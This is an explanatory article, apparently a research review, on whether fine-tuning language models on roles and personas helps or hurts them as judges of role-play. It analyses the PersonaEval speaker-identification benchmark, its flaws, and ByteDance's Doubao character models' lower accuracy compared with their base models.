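# Does training a language model on roles and personas help or hurt it as an evaluator?

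## What is a model evaluator, and what does role training change in it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Developers use these models to answer questions, write code, hold conversations and grade the output of other models. A model that grades other models' output is called an evaluator, or judge. Among other things, evaluators grade role-play, in which a model converses as a particular character, such as a figure from a novel, a historical person or a companion the user has invented.

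Developers of role-play products often train a model further on characters and their dialogue. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that two such commercial models from ByteDance recognised speakers less well than the models they were made from. One might have expected training on so many characters to make them good judges of how another model plays one. How widely the finding applies depends on what role training changes in a model and on what an evaluator has to do.

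### Why models grade role-play

Role-play has no single correct reply. If Harry Potter accuses Malfoy of plotting, Ron Weasley could reply in many ways that a reader would accept. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure the overlap between a reply and a reference text, so a good reply that uses different words scores lower.

Human raters can handle this variety, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree with one another, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that this limits reproducibility when evaluation has to run continuously during training. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) says that in role-play research, hand labelling cost too much for earlier teams to compare all the relevant models and varied too much for later teams to reproduce the scores.

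A language model can follow a written instruction such as "rate how well this reply fits the character" and apply it to thousands of replies. Developers use these ratings to rank models. They also use them to filter synthetic training data and turn them into rewards for further training, so an evaluator's mistakes can end up in the next model.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates evaluators, which read model output, from annotators, which label other text. In PersonaEval, a model identifies which of several described characters spoke a line. This task, called role identification, is strictly annotation because the dialogues come from novels, scripts and video transcripts. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a precondition for grading because a judge that cannot tell who is speaking cannot credibly say how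 well the part is played. Their argument is reasonable, but a high score on role identification would not by itself make a model a good judge of acting.

### Three formats

In the simplest format, the evaluator reads one response and gives it a score, such as 4 out of 5 for fidelity to the character. This takes one model call per response, but the scores can be coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge produced only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of response pairs tied.

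Pairwise choice avoids most ties. The evaluator sees an instruction *i* and two responses, *r*ₘ and *r*ₙ, and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function from (*i*, *r*ₘ, *r*ₙ) to either *m* or *n*. When the judge in the best-of-N study compared 7,000 pairs directly, it found differences that didn't show in the separate scores. But comparison can also amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

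In classification, the evaluator chooses from a fixed list of answers. For role identification, Lu and colleagues show a judge a role-play dialogue and four characters, and the judge picks the one portrayed. The judge also answers two nearly true-or-false questions: whether a reply agrees with supplied facts about the character, and whether the model admitted ignorance when, for example, someone asked Harry Potter to implement quicksort in Python. Because each item has a right answer, researchers can score the judge itself.

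The answer format affects how consistent a model's verdicts are. *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had a model judge the same 50 cases three times and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Averaged over five dimensions, alpha was 0.42 for free scoring and 0.59 for closed questions. It rose to 0.76 when the model also reasoned step by step before answering the closed questions, compared with 0.80 for human annotators. The format and the reasoning each accounted for roughly half of the improvement, without any training. A test that changes the format or prompt along with the model cannot show which change made the difference.

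### What fine-tuning does

Role training usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a finished model to reproduce example outputs word by word. For a prompt *x* and a target response of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability the model gives to the next target token after the prompt and the earlier target tokens. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 1 it adds nothing.

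*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the target at each position as "one-hot", meaning that the observed token should have probability 1 and every other token 0. An update raises the observed token's raw score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability, and lowers each other token's raw score in proportion to that token's own probability. This happens even when another token would have been just as good, as is common in dialogue.

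Take a line from one of the PersonaEval items: "You're getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy, Harry." The speaker is Ron. A role-training example would put Ron's profile and Harry's preceding words in the prompt, with this line as the target. Training makes the line likelier when the prompt describes Ron. An evaluator faces the reverse problem, because it has the line and must find the speaker. With *c* running over the candidate characters, Bayes' rule gives

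$$P(\text{Ron} \mid \text{line}) = \frac{P(\text{line} \mid \text{Ron})\,P(\text{Ron})}{\sum_c P(\text{line} \mid c)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line has only two candidate speakers, equally likely beforehand, and that the model initially gives it a probability of 2 in a million if Ron is speaking and 3 in a million if Hermione is. The probability that Ron is the speaker is then 2/5, or 40%. Training raises the line's probability under Ron to 10 in a million. If its probability under Hermione stays at 3, the probability that Ron is the speaker rises to 77%. But both characters share the same network, and the model may have learned only that this is how people answer Harry. If the line's probability under Hermione rises to 15, the probability that Ron is the speaker is still 40%. The SFT loss is the same in both cases because it contains no term for Hermione.

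Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) call this kind of training one-sided in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*. In their example, training a model to answer that 9.9 is bigger than 9.11 makes the right ending more likely, but the wrong one may remain likely too. To fix this, they add a second term to the loss that makes other possible outputs less likely.

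Changing the training target can also supply the missing comparison. If the prompt contains the dialogue and the candidates, and the target is the single word "Ron", ordinary SFT makes other tokens, including "Hermione", less likely. The same loss can therefore train a model to play a role or to judge, depending on the examples.

Training on roles need not harm judgement, but any benefit has to carry over from playing roles to judging answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likens producing an answer to recalling a name, and checking one to picking the name from a list. It describes models as generally better at checking. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found large mismatches between the answers a model favours when generating and those it favours when checking, in tasks from question answering to next-word prediction.

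Developers can use SFT to update all of a model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or to train only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

"Role-tuned" can describe a model changed heavily by full tuning or more lightly by LoRA, which can better protect earlier abilities. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training the small language model BERT-base on one task after another caused average forgetting of 19.9% with full tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. However, final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full tuning. LoRA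 also doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that forgetting increases as the rank goes up.

### What counts as role data

The phrase "role data" covers at least five kinds of material.

- Facts about a character. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, generated 20,484 question-and-answer samples of this kind. For Iron Man they might cover how Tony Stark built his first suit in captivity, or what an entrepreneur like him would know about business.
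- Persona identity, meaning who the character is and where the character's knowledge stops. Lu and colleagues covered 3,902 characters and included questions a character should be unable to answer, such as asking Alice from Wonderland about "Family Guy".
- In-character dialogue. For *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), a commercial model played 25 characters, each in one version for male users and one for female users, while a second model played the user. Dialogue data can be almost pure style: most of RoleLLM's samples, 147,609 of them, are ordinary instructions answered in a character's voice. Its Hannibal Lecter counts a list of three fruits and replies "Three, my dear."
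- Matching tasks, in which the model reads a dialogue and says which traits in a profile it displays.
- Judgements, such as scores or preferences between replies. For the test set in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing compared replies along seven dimensions of role-play.

The first three kinds teach a model to write a character's words, while the others teach it to comment on existing text, which is much closer to an evaluator's work.

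Yu and colleagues trained two open models on a mixture of role-play dialogue, matching tasks and ordinary chit-chat, using the same SFT loss for all three. They extracted 3,552 dialogues, with 311 characters, from 123 novels and scripts. From each dialogue they derived five matching tasks, on character, speaking style, emotion, relationship and personality, and GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step reasoning and the answers. They included the chit-chat to preserve general conversation. The ratio of dialogue to matching tasks to chit-chat was 1:5:4, so only a tenth of the mixture was role-play.

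With the full mixture, average performance on the matching tasks rose from 63.5 to 85.7 for Qwen2-7B and from 71.9 to 89.4 for Mistral-Nemo. With dialogue and chit-chat alone, both models struggled at matching, and Yu and colleagues write that the models' reasoning declined, though they illustrate this with cases and give no scores. GPT-4o supplied both the training answers and the reference answers, so part of the gain may be agreement with GPT-4o's habits. Even so, the contrast suggests that the composition of the data matters more than its subject. *OSPD* (2026) adds 3,500 of the profile-dialogue pairs to its own training set.

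ByteDance's training for the two models in PersonaEval was also a mixture. Zhou and colleagues list role knowledge, identity recognition, dialogue alignment, behaviour alignment and instruction tuning, but do not give the proportions. We cannot attribute a result for those models to any one component.

### Three comparisons to keep apart

Claims about specialised evaluators rest on comparisons that answer different questions.

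- Comparing a role-tuned model with its starting model shows what the role data changed.
- Comparing a judge-tuned model, one fine-tuned on judgements, with its starting model shows what training on judgements changed. A gain here is no evidence that practice at playing characters helps.
- Comparing a small tuned model with a large prompted one, which works from instructions alone, helps a buyer choose between them. The two differ in size, original training and cost as well as in tuning, so the result does not isolate the effect of any of these.

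In the matching scores above, training raised Qwen2-7B from 63.5 to 85.7. The tuned model also beat GLM-4-9B, a somewhat larger untuned model that scored 80.5. The second comparison is useful for choosing a model, but it is easily confused with the first, which measures the effect of the training.

### What the tests measure

"General reasoning" is also ambiguous, since researchers may use it to mean mathematics, formal logic, tool use (choosing and calling outside programs) or working out what a speaker knows and wants. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a role-play model, uses typical general benchmarks, which cover school and professional exams, commonsense and science questions, grade-school mathematics and programming. None of them tests whether the model can infer who is talking. Zhou and colleagues name three abilities that role identification needs: taking another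 person's perspective, inferring intent, and understanding what a remark means in its social setting. A model could lose some of these abilities while remaining good at mathematics, or the reverse.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. A judge that names the correct speaker in 45 of 100 dialogues has an accuracy of 45%. Guessing among four candidates would give 25%.

When there is no right answer, researchers measure a judge's agreement with humans instead of its accuracy. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) compares the judge's verdict of win, loss or tie with the majority view of three annotators, so 48 matches in 60 comparisons would be 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information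 Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), kappa between the model judges was 0.47 for role-play, which is only moderate agreement.

Other teams report correlation, which measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's scores correlated with those of two annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 between the annotators. *ArcANE* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.92, but its annotators started from the judge's scores and adjusted them, which tends to produce agreement.

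Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the two usual measures, and for both of them lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* verdicts into groups *B*ₘ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

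$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A judge that states 80% confidence in each of 100 verdicts and gets 60 right has an ECE of 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed the Malfoy line to Hermione with a confidence of 0.75, although Harry complains about Ron in his thoughts just before it. The squared error for that wrong verdict is 0.75², or about 0.56, compared with about 0.06 for a correct verdict at the same confidence.

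The two measures can diverge. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a perfect ECE of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts a person should check. Its Brier score is 0.24, and a judge that was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones could get a lower, better score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback have damaged calibration even where accuracy improved.

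## How well do general models recognise who is speaking?

In mid-2025, most general-purpose models named the right speaker in 40% to 60% of PersonaEval items. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.8%, while human volunteers scored 90.8% on a small separate sample. Zhou and colleagues concluded that model evaluators were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play. Part of the gap is real, but several features of the test lower the models' scores for reasons that have little to do with grading.

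### How the test works

Zhou and colleagues worry that if a grader loses track of who said what, it may credit one character with another's behaviour, or mark a character down for someone else's inconsistency.

Each item is a two-turn dialogue. The model is told who speaks first and must identify who replies. It reads a profile of each candidate, reasons step by step and gives each candidate a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The answer counts as correct if the true speaker gets the highest probability.

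There are three tracks:

- Literary has 26,208 items from English novels, with four candidates each.
- Drama has 1,658 items from Chinese screenplays, also with four candidates.
- Expertise has 699 items from a *Wired* video series in which an expert explains one subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and another expert. The model chooses among these five levels, so this track tests whether it can tell whom an explanation is meant for.

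The Literary track supplies 92% of the items, so an overall score is nearly the same thing as a score on English novels.

Zhou and colleagues made the novel and screenplay items difficult by choosing wrong candidates who resemble the true speaker. They used three embedding models, each of which turns a character profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. With each model, they selected the wrong character whose profile was closest to the true speaker's.

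They also removed easy items, starting with replies of fewer than 25 tokens, since a reply like "Exactly." could come from anyone. They then ran Qwen-max, a large model from Alibaba, and discarded every item on which it gave the right answer a probability above 50%. Of more than 110,000 items, 28,565 remained.

### Harry, Ron and the missing clue

In the item about Malfoy, Harry says he overheard Malfoy talking with Snape and wants to know what Malfoy is up to. The text gives Harry's thought in brackets: "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" The unknown speaker replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed. The candidates are Hermione, Ginny, Ron and Harry.

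Zhou and colleagues identify the speaker in two steps. Harry is thinking about Ron's failure to understand, and the reply addresses Harry and plays down his concern, so the speaker is Ron. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione and gave Ron only 0.10. It correctly ruled out Harry because he had just spoken, then compared the reply's tone with the profiles. It judged the tone cautious and logical, like Hermione, and too measured for Ron. Its explanation doesn't mention Harry's thought.

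Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar mistake on a passage from *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* in which the unnamed speaker, Harry, recalls something "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude gave Ron 0.85, explaining that he would naturally quote his father, but Ron would have called him "Dad".

One weakness of the Malfoy item is that a language model may have written some of its clues. Zhou and colleagues describe all their source material as human-authored, but the Literary track comes from an existing dataset. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how that dataset was built from 771 books. Speech always comes from the book, but a language model could either extract a character's thoughts and actions or infer them from the context. A model also wrote the character profiles. Harry's thought about Ron, on which the solution depends, may therefore be a model's addition, and so may the careful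 thought attached to the reply, which Gemini cited as evidence for Hermione. Ron, Hermione and Ginny all seem possible from the spoken words alone.

### The scores

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 model versions. Eleven scored between 40% and 60% overall, four scored lower and four scored higher. The table gives the accuracy of ten of the 19, in per cent.

| Model | All items | Literary | Drama | Expertise |
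|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 41.4 | 41.8 | 30.1 | 50.5 |
| o3-mini | 41.7 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.0 | 54.3 | 48.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 63.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
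| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |

A model may be able to score above 25% by guessing. In four of the five items that Zhou and colleagues print, the first speaker is also one of the four candidates for the second turn. A model that rules that character out and guesses among the other three would score 33%, about what GPT-3.5-turbo scored.

Top-two accuracy looks more hopeful but calls for the same caution, because a random ordering of three live candidates would put the right speaker first or second 67% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92.6% of items, but GPT-3.5-turbo managed it in only 71.6%. Zhou and colleagues take such results as a sign that many models partly understand the dialogues.

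Only some of the models were well calibrated, although Zhou and colleagues also say that the models express appropriate uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an expected calibration error of 4.9 percentage points and Grok-3-beta one of 4.4, but the error was above 20 points for 11 of the 19 versions. Kimi-K2, one of those 11, was right on 52.4% of items and had an error of 26.6 points. A developer who wanted to send only the doubtful verdicts to a person could not rely on the confidence of most of these models to identify them.

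Three models with 32 billion parameters (trainable numbers) allow a more controlled comparison. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.7%. A version fine-tuned on reasoning produced by the larger DeepSeek-R1 (a process called distillation) scored 41.4%. QwQ-32B, from the same developer as Qwen2.5, learned to reason through reinforcement learning and scored 54.0%. Zhou and colleagues infer that copied reasoning transfers poorly to this task and that reasoning a model develops through its own training transfers better. But they tested only one model of each kind, and the training data differed, so the gaps could reflect the quality or amount of training rather than the method.

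Not every reasoning model did well. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored less than a point above GPT-4o overall and 27 points below it on the Expertise track. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, beat QwQ-32B overall. Zhou and colleagues' table shows that the two best models were reasoning models and that reasoning helped within the Qwen family, but it doesn't support their claim that reasoning models "consistently outperform others".

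### Examples help, voting doesn't

Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of improving a model without training it, both on the Literary track. The first was few-shot prompting, or putting solved examples in the prompt. With five examples, Qwen-max's score rose from 35.9% to 46.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 43.3% to 54.1%.

Most of the gain came from the first example, which raised Qwen-max to 44.2% and DeepSeek-V3 to 50.5%. Going from three examples to five added half a point or less. The first example probably helped by showing what sort of evidence is useful for the task, since one example can't convey much about thousands of characters. This suggests that the original failure was partly a misunderstanding of the task. The examples also cut DeepSeek-V3's expected calibration error from 22.9 to 14.5 points, but Qwen-max's stayed at about 30.

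The second method was self-consistency, in which the model answers the same item several times and the most common answer is used. Voting over three or five answers made almost no difference, and neither did a weighted average.

Majority voting can fail to raise a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two plausible speakers, and picks the right one 60% of the time on one item and 40% of the time on another. A majority of five votes is then right 68% of the time on the first item and 32% on the second, so average accuracy stays at 50%. Voting reduces random errors, but a model that takes a measured tone as a sign that Hermione is speaking will tend to do so in every vote.

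### What the human score rests on

The human figure comes from 20 volunteers, 10 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Each answered 50 items without a time limit. Zhou and colleagues drew the items from those that DeepSeek-R1 had answered confidently but incorrectly. Individual scores ranged from 82% to 98%.

Zhou and colleagues call this choice conservative because people did well even on items that a strong model got wrong, and they expect people would have scored even higher on a random sample. They may be right, but an item that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong isn't necessarily hard for a person. DeepSeek-R1's score on this sample is zero by construction, and Zhou and colleagues don't report other models' scores on it. The 90.8% and 68.8% scores, 22 points apart, therefore come from different items as well as different judges. People and models would need to answer the same random sample for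 a fair estimate of the gap.

The study does show that a strong model was confidently wrong about items that educated readers usually got right, but this applies mainly to novels, because 45 of the 50 items were Literary. People answered 93% of those correctly. They got 60% on the three Drama items and 87.5% on the two Expertise items, but these items are too few to measure human ability on those tracks.

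### Faulty items

Two of the five printed items have faults. One, from *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates. DeepSeek-V3 identified the duplication and gave each name 0.50. Both were wrong, because Huckleberry spoke the first turn and Tom Sawyer replied. The fourth candidate was Uncle Tom, from a different novel, so a careful reader could find the answer by elimination.

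The other is from *A Storm of Swords*, and its candidates include Tywin twice, as "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister". The speaker talks sarcastically about whether his father would forgive him. According to the accompanying analysis, the speaker is Tywin's son Tyrion, not Tywin, yet the item's labelled answer is Tywin. If the benchmark contains the same label, a model that correctly answers "Tyrion" is marked wrong. QwQ-32B chose Jaime with complete confidence, which is wrong whether the speaker is Tywin or Tyrion.

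The way the benchmark was built makes both faults more likely. Wang and colleagues used a language model to merge different names for the same character, such as Lord Snow and Jon Snow. When the model misses a pair, two near-identical profiles remain, and a search for similar profiles is likely to put both in the same item.

The filter keeps almost every mislabelled item, because Qwen-max will rarely give more than 50% to an answer that is plainly wrong. Since the filter discards about three-quarters of the whole pool, mislabelled items could become nearly four times as common as before.

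The human study gives a rough upper limit on how many items are mislabelled. People disagreed with the answer key on 9.2% of their answers. If they nearly always disagree with the key when an item is mislabelled, at most about 9% of that sample is mislabelled. The sample came from DeepSeek-R1's errors, which make up about 35% of the benchmark and are where wrong labels should be most common. This suggests that at most roughly 3% of all items are mislabelled. However, the sample had only 50 items, and Zhou and colleagues may have avoided faulty ones when they chose them. On these figures, wrong labels account for only a small part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31% error rate.

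### What the filter does to the scores

The filter has a larger effect. It removed every item on which Qwen-max gave the right speaker a probability above 50%, so the model's 36.1% accuracy on the rest is a poor measure of its ability on ordinary dialogue. If this rule accounted for all the discarded items, Qwen-max would have been right on about 83% of the original pool. The true figure would differ because some items were discarded for being too short, but it was probably far above 36%.

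Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their items are most reliably hard for the Qwen family and for models of similar ability. This gives models that make different mistakes from Qwen-max an advantage in comparisons between developers. It may also exaggerate the gain from reasoning within the Qwen family, since Qwen2.5-32B probably shares more of Qwen-max's errors than QwQ-32B does. Zhou and colleagues recommend filtering future versions with several different models.

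The short context also lowers scores. A novel normally surrounds its dialogue with narration and earlier conversation, and PersonaEval leaves out nearly all of this. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) tested systems on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels with the surrounding text left in. A system built on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, named the right speaker for 89.8% of all quotations and for 81.8% of those where the narrator gave no cue such as "she said". A much smaller model they trained for the task reached 94.5% overall.

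These results don't show that Llama-3-8b understands characters better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Michel and colleagues did not filter for difficult quotations, counted only characters who appear at least ten times, and used long stretches of conversation, where a system can follow the alternation of speakers. But a grader that reads a whole scene is closer to their setting than to Zhou and colleagues' two isolated turns. Zhou and colleagues call the two-turn format a first step and want to see longer dialogues.

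But famous names may make the test easier, because a model may recognise a scene it has read before. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models consistently played characters better under their original names than under anonymous ones. That experiment tested playing characters rather than identifying them, but the same advantage could apply here. Zhou and colleagues supply profiles so that missing knowledge matters less, but their solution to the *Storm of Swords* item still depends on knowing that Tyrion has visited Castle Black and Jaime has not. PersonaEval therefore measures a mixture of inference and memory.

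### Later models

All 19 versions date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer models may score higher than 68.8%. Scores were already rising quickly. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 38.2%, and the March 2025 version scored 43.4%.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested a related skill by comparing how well people and models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several, which also requires keeping track of who is who. One person came first, with 95.7%, followed by several models that beat all 72 other human annotators. The number of such models grew while the article was in preparation. Working out what a pronoun refers to is a narrower task than recognising a character from a remark, so these results don't show how current models would score on PersonaEval, but they make it unsafe to assume that the human lead of 2025 still holds.

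### Does a grader need this skill?

In most role-play evaluation, the prompt names the character, includes a profile and labels each turn with its speaker. The grader has to judge whether a reply suits the character, but doesn't have to identify who is speaking.

In *Reasoning LLM Improves Speaker Recognition in Long-form TV Dramas*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked a model 18,399 questions about the plots of 11 series. The model answered 21.6% correctly without speaker labels on the subtitles, 70.3% with labels from an automatic method based mainly on voices and faces, and 80.8% with the true labels. Zhou and colleagues are therefore right that a judge needs to know who is speaking, but it need not work this out itself if the prompt includes speaker labels.

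A better argument for their test is that failures at identification may reveal a crude idea of the character, which would also distort grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected Ron as the speaker because the reply seemed too measured for him, although the line is Ron's in the book. Had the prompt named Ron and asked how well the line suited him, the same reasoning could have led to a low score for the author's own dialogue, because supplying the name doesn't correct the model's idea of him.

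But a grader can judge a line well without being able to identify its speaker, because many good lines would suit several characters. If a reply fits Ron and Hermione equally well, a grader should give it a high mark for either but could only guess which of them said it. PersonaEval makes such cases common by choosing candidates with similar profiles. Conversely, a catchphrase can make a speaker easy to identify even in a clumsy imitation.

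Direct comparisons with human graders are more encouraging than the PersonaEval scores. For *Persona-Pruner* (2026), 50 people ranked the output of five models on storyline, human-likeness and fidelity to the character. Their average rankings correlated at 0.87 with those of two model judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B. PersonaEval tested neither judge, but larger models from both families scored below 50% on it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) also reports strong agreement between Gemini 2.0 Flash and human evaluators, both in choosing between two replies and in rating them.

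However, averages over many replies hide mistakes about individual ones. A judge can misread Ron in one scene and Hermione in the next and still rank five systems correctly. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but not for choosing which reply to keep or reward. Agreement between models is even weaker evidence of accuracy. In *From Facts to Insights*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly identical scores and ranked the systems in the same order, but this could be because both were accurate or because both had the same biases.

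Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the models that identify speakers best also grade role-play most like people. Until someone tests the same judges on both tasks, a PersonaEval score is evidence about one skill that a grader may use. The benchmark gives stronger evidence when it compares a role-tuned model with its starting model, as Zhou and colleagues also did, because both models face the same items, with the same faults.

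## Did training on role data help models recognise the speaker?

Role training made speaker recognition worse in both cases that Zhou and colleagues tested. They ran two of ByteDance's general models, Doubao-pro and the newer Doubao-1.5-pro, and the character version of each on PersonaEval's three tracks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an estimate of chance variation, in percentage points, in the last column.

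| Starting model | Track | Starting model's score | Character version's score | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | Literary | 41.8 | 37.1 | −4.7 | 0.4 |
| Doubao-pro | Drama | 43.8 | 28.0 | −15.8 | 1.6 |
| Doubao-pro | Expertise | 50.6 | 37.5 | −13.1 | 2.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Literary | 44.9 | 38.7 | −6.2 | 0.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Drama | 47.6 | 34.1 | −13.5 | 1.7 |
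| Doubao-1.5-pro | Expertise | 57.2 | 54.8 | −2.4 | 2.7 |

Accuracy, weighted by the number of items in each track, fell from about 42% to 37% for the older pair and from 45% to 39% for the newer one.

### Which falls are larger than chance?

Two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same score, because each will be lucky on some items. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* items, the standard error of the difference is

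$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the newer pair on Drama, which has 1,658 items, the standard error of the difference is √((0.476 × 0.524 + 0.341 × 0.659)/1658), or 1.7 percentage points. The 13.5-point fall is eight standard errors, and chance seldom produces a gap of more than two. The Literary falls are smaller in points, but that track has 26,208 items, so they are 11 and 14 standard errors. On Expertise, which has only 699 items, the older model's fall is five standard errors and the newer model's is less than one.

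The two versions answered the same items, but the formula treats them as separate samples, so it usually overstates the standard error. If only 10% of the Expertise items changed between right and wrong, the standard error for the newer pair would be 1.2 points, and the 2.4-point fall would be two standard errors. But many Expertise items come from the same few conversations, so the 699 items carry less information than 699 unrelated ones would. The newer model may have lost a little on this track or nothing. The other five falls would still exceed two standard errors even if the true errors were double those in the table.

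These calculations account for chance in the choice of items but not in the choice of models. There are only two pairs of models, both from one company that may well have used similar data for each.

### Where the losses were largest

Both models lost the most on Drama, where one might have expected role training to help. The track consists of scripted conversation in Chinese, probably the main language of ByteDance's role-play customers. Zhou and colleagues say it depends more on conversational style than the novels do. The older character version scored 28.0%, about the same as GPT-4o and below the 33% that a model can reach by elimination and guessing.

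The Expertise results suggest that role training harmed the two models in different ways. This track has no fictional characters, so a model cannot fail it by misremembering a novel. The older model still lost 13.1 points, which suggests that role training damaged something more general or changed how the model responds to this kind of prompt. The newer model lost 13.5 points on Drama but little or nothing on Expertise, which suggests that it did not suffer a broad loss of reasoning ability, since that should have lowered both scores.

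Zhou and colleagues also found that moving from Doubao-pro to Doubao-1.5-pro added 3.1 points on Literary, 3.8 on Drama and 6.6 on Expertise. Role training lowered scores by more than that on Literary and Drama, so the older general model beats the newer character model on both. Of the four models, Doubao-1.5-pro would be the best choice of judge on every track.

### Less accurate, but sometimes less overconfident

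The newer model's results on the other measures are more mixed. Each cell in this table gives the starting model's figure, then the character version's. Lower is better for the two error measures.

| Starting model | Track | Top-two accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Brier score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | Literary | 79.2 → 69.0 | 18.5 → 25.7 | 18.0 → 20.6 |
| Doubao-pro | Drama | 70.0 → 58.0 | 25.1 → 37.5 | 19.3 → 23.9 |
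| Doubao-pro | Expertise | 77.1 → 63.9 | 12.7 → 12.7 | 13.1 → 15.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Literary | 79.1 → 77.8 | 21.6 → 11.1 | 17.5 → 17.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Drama | 75.3 → 66.8 | 22.6 → 20.6 | 17.4 → 19.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Expertise | 82.0 → 78.8 | 10.2 → 17.7 | 12.0 → 12.8 |

On the Literary track, the newer character version had about half the calibration error of its starting model. Its Brier score of 17.1 was slightly better than the starting model's and the best of the four models. This is the clearest result in favour of role training in the comparison, and it comes from the track with by far the most items.

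The improvement probably came from lower confidence. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by no more than its expected calibration error. The character version was right on 38.7% of items and had a calibration error of 11.1 points, so its average confidence was at most about 50%. If the starting model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 66%. The character version therefore made fewer confident mistakes, which is useful in a judge, but it was right less often.

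After training, the model still ranked the right speaker in its top two on 77.8% of Literary items, only slightly fewer than before, but it ranked that speaker second on 39% of items, up from 34%. Much of the loss therefore came from choosing wrongly between two plausible speakers. Some of it could also come from ties, since a less confident model may give two characters the same probability more often, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they score ties.

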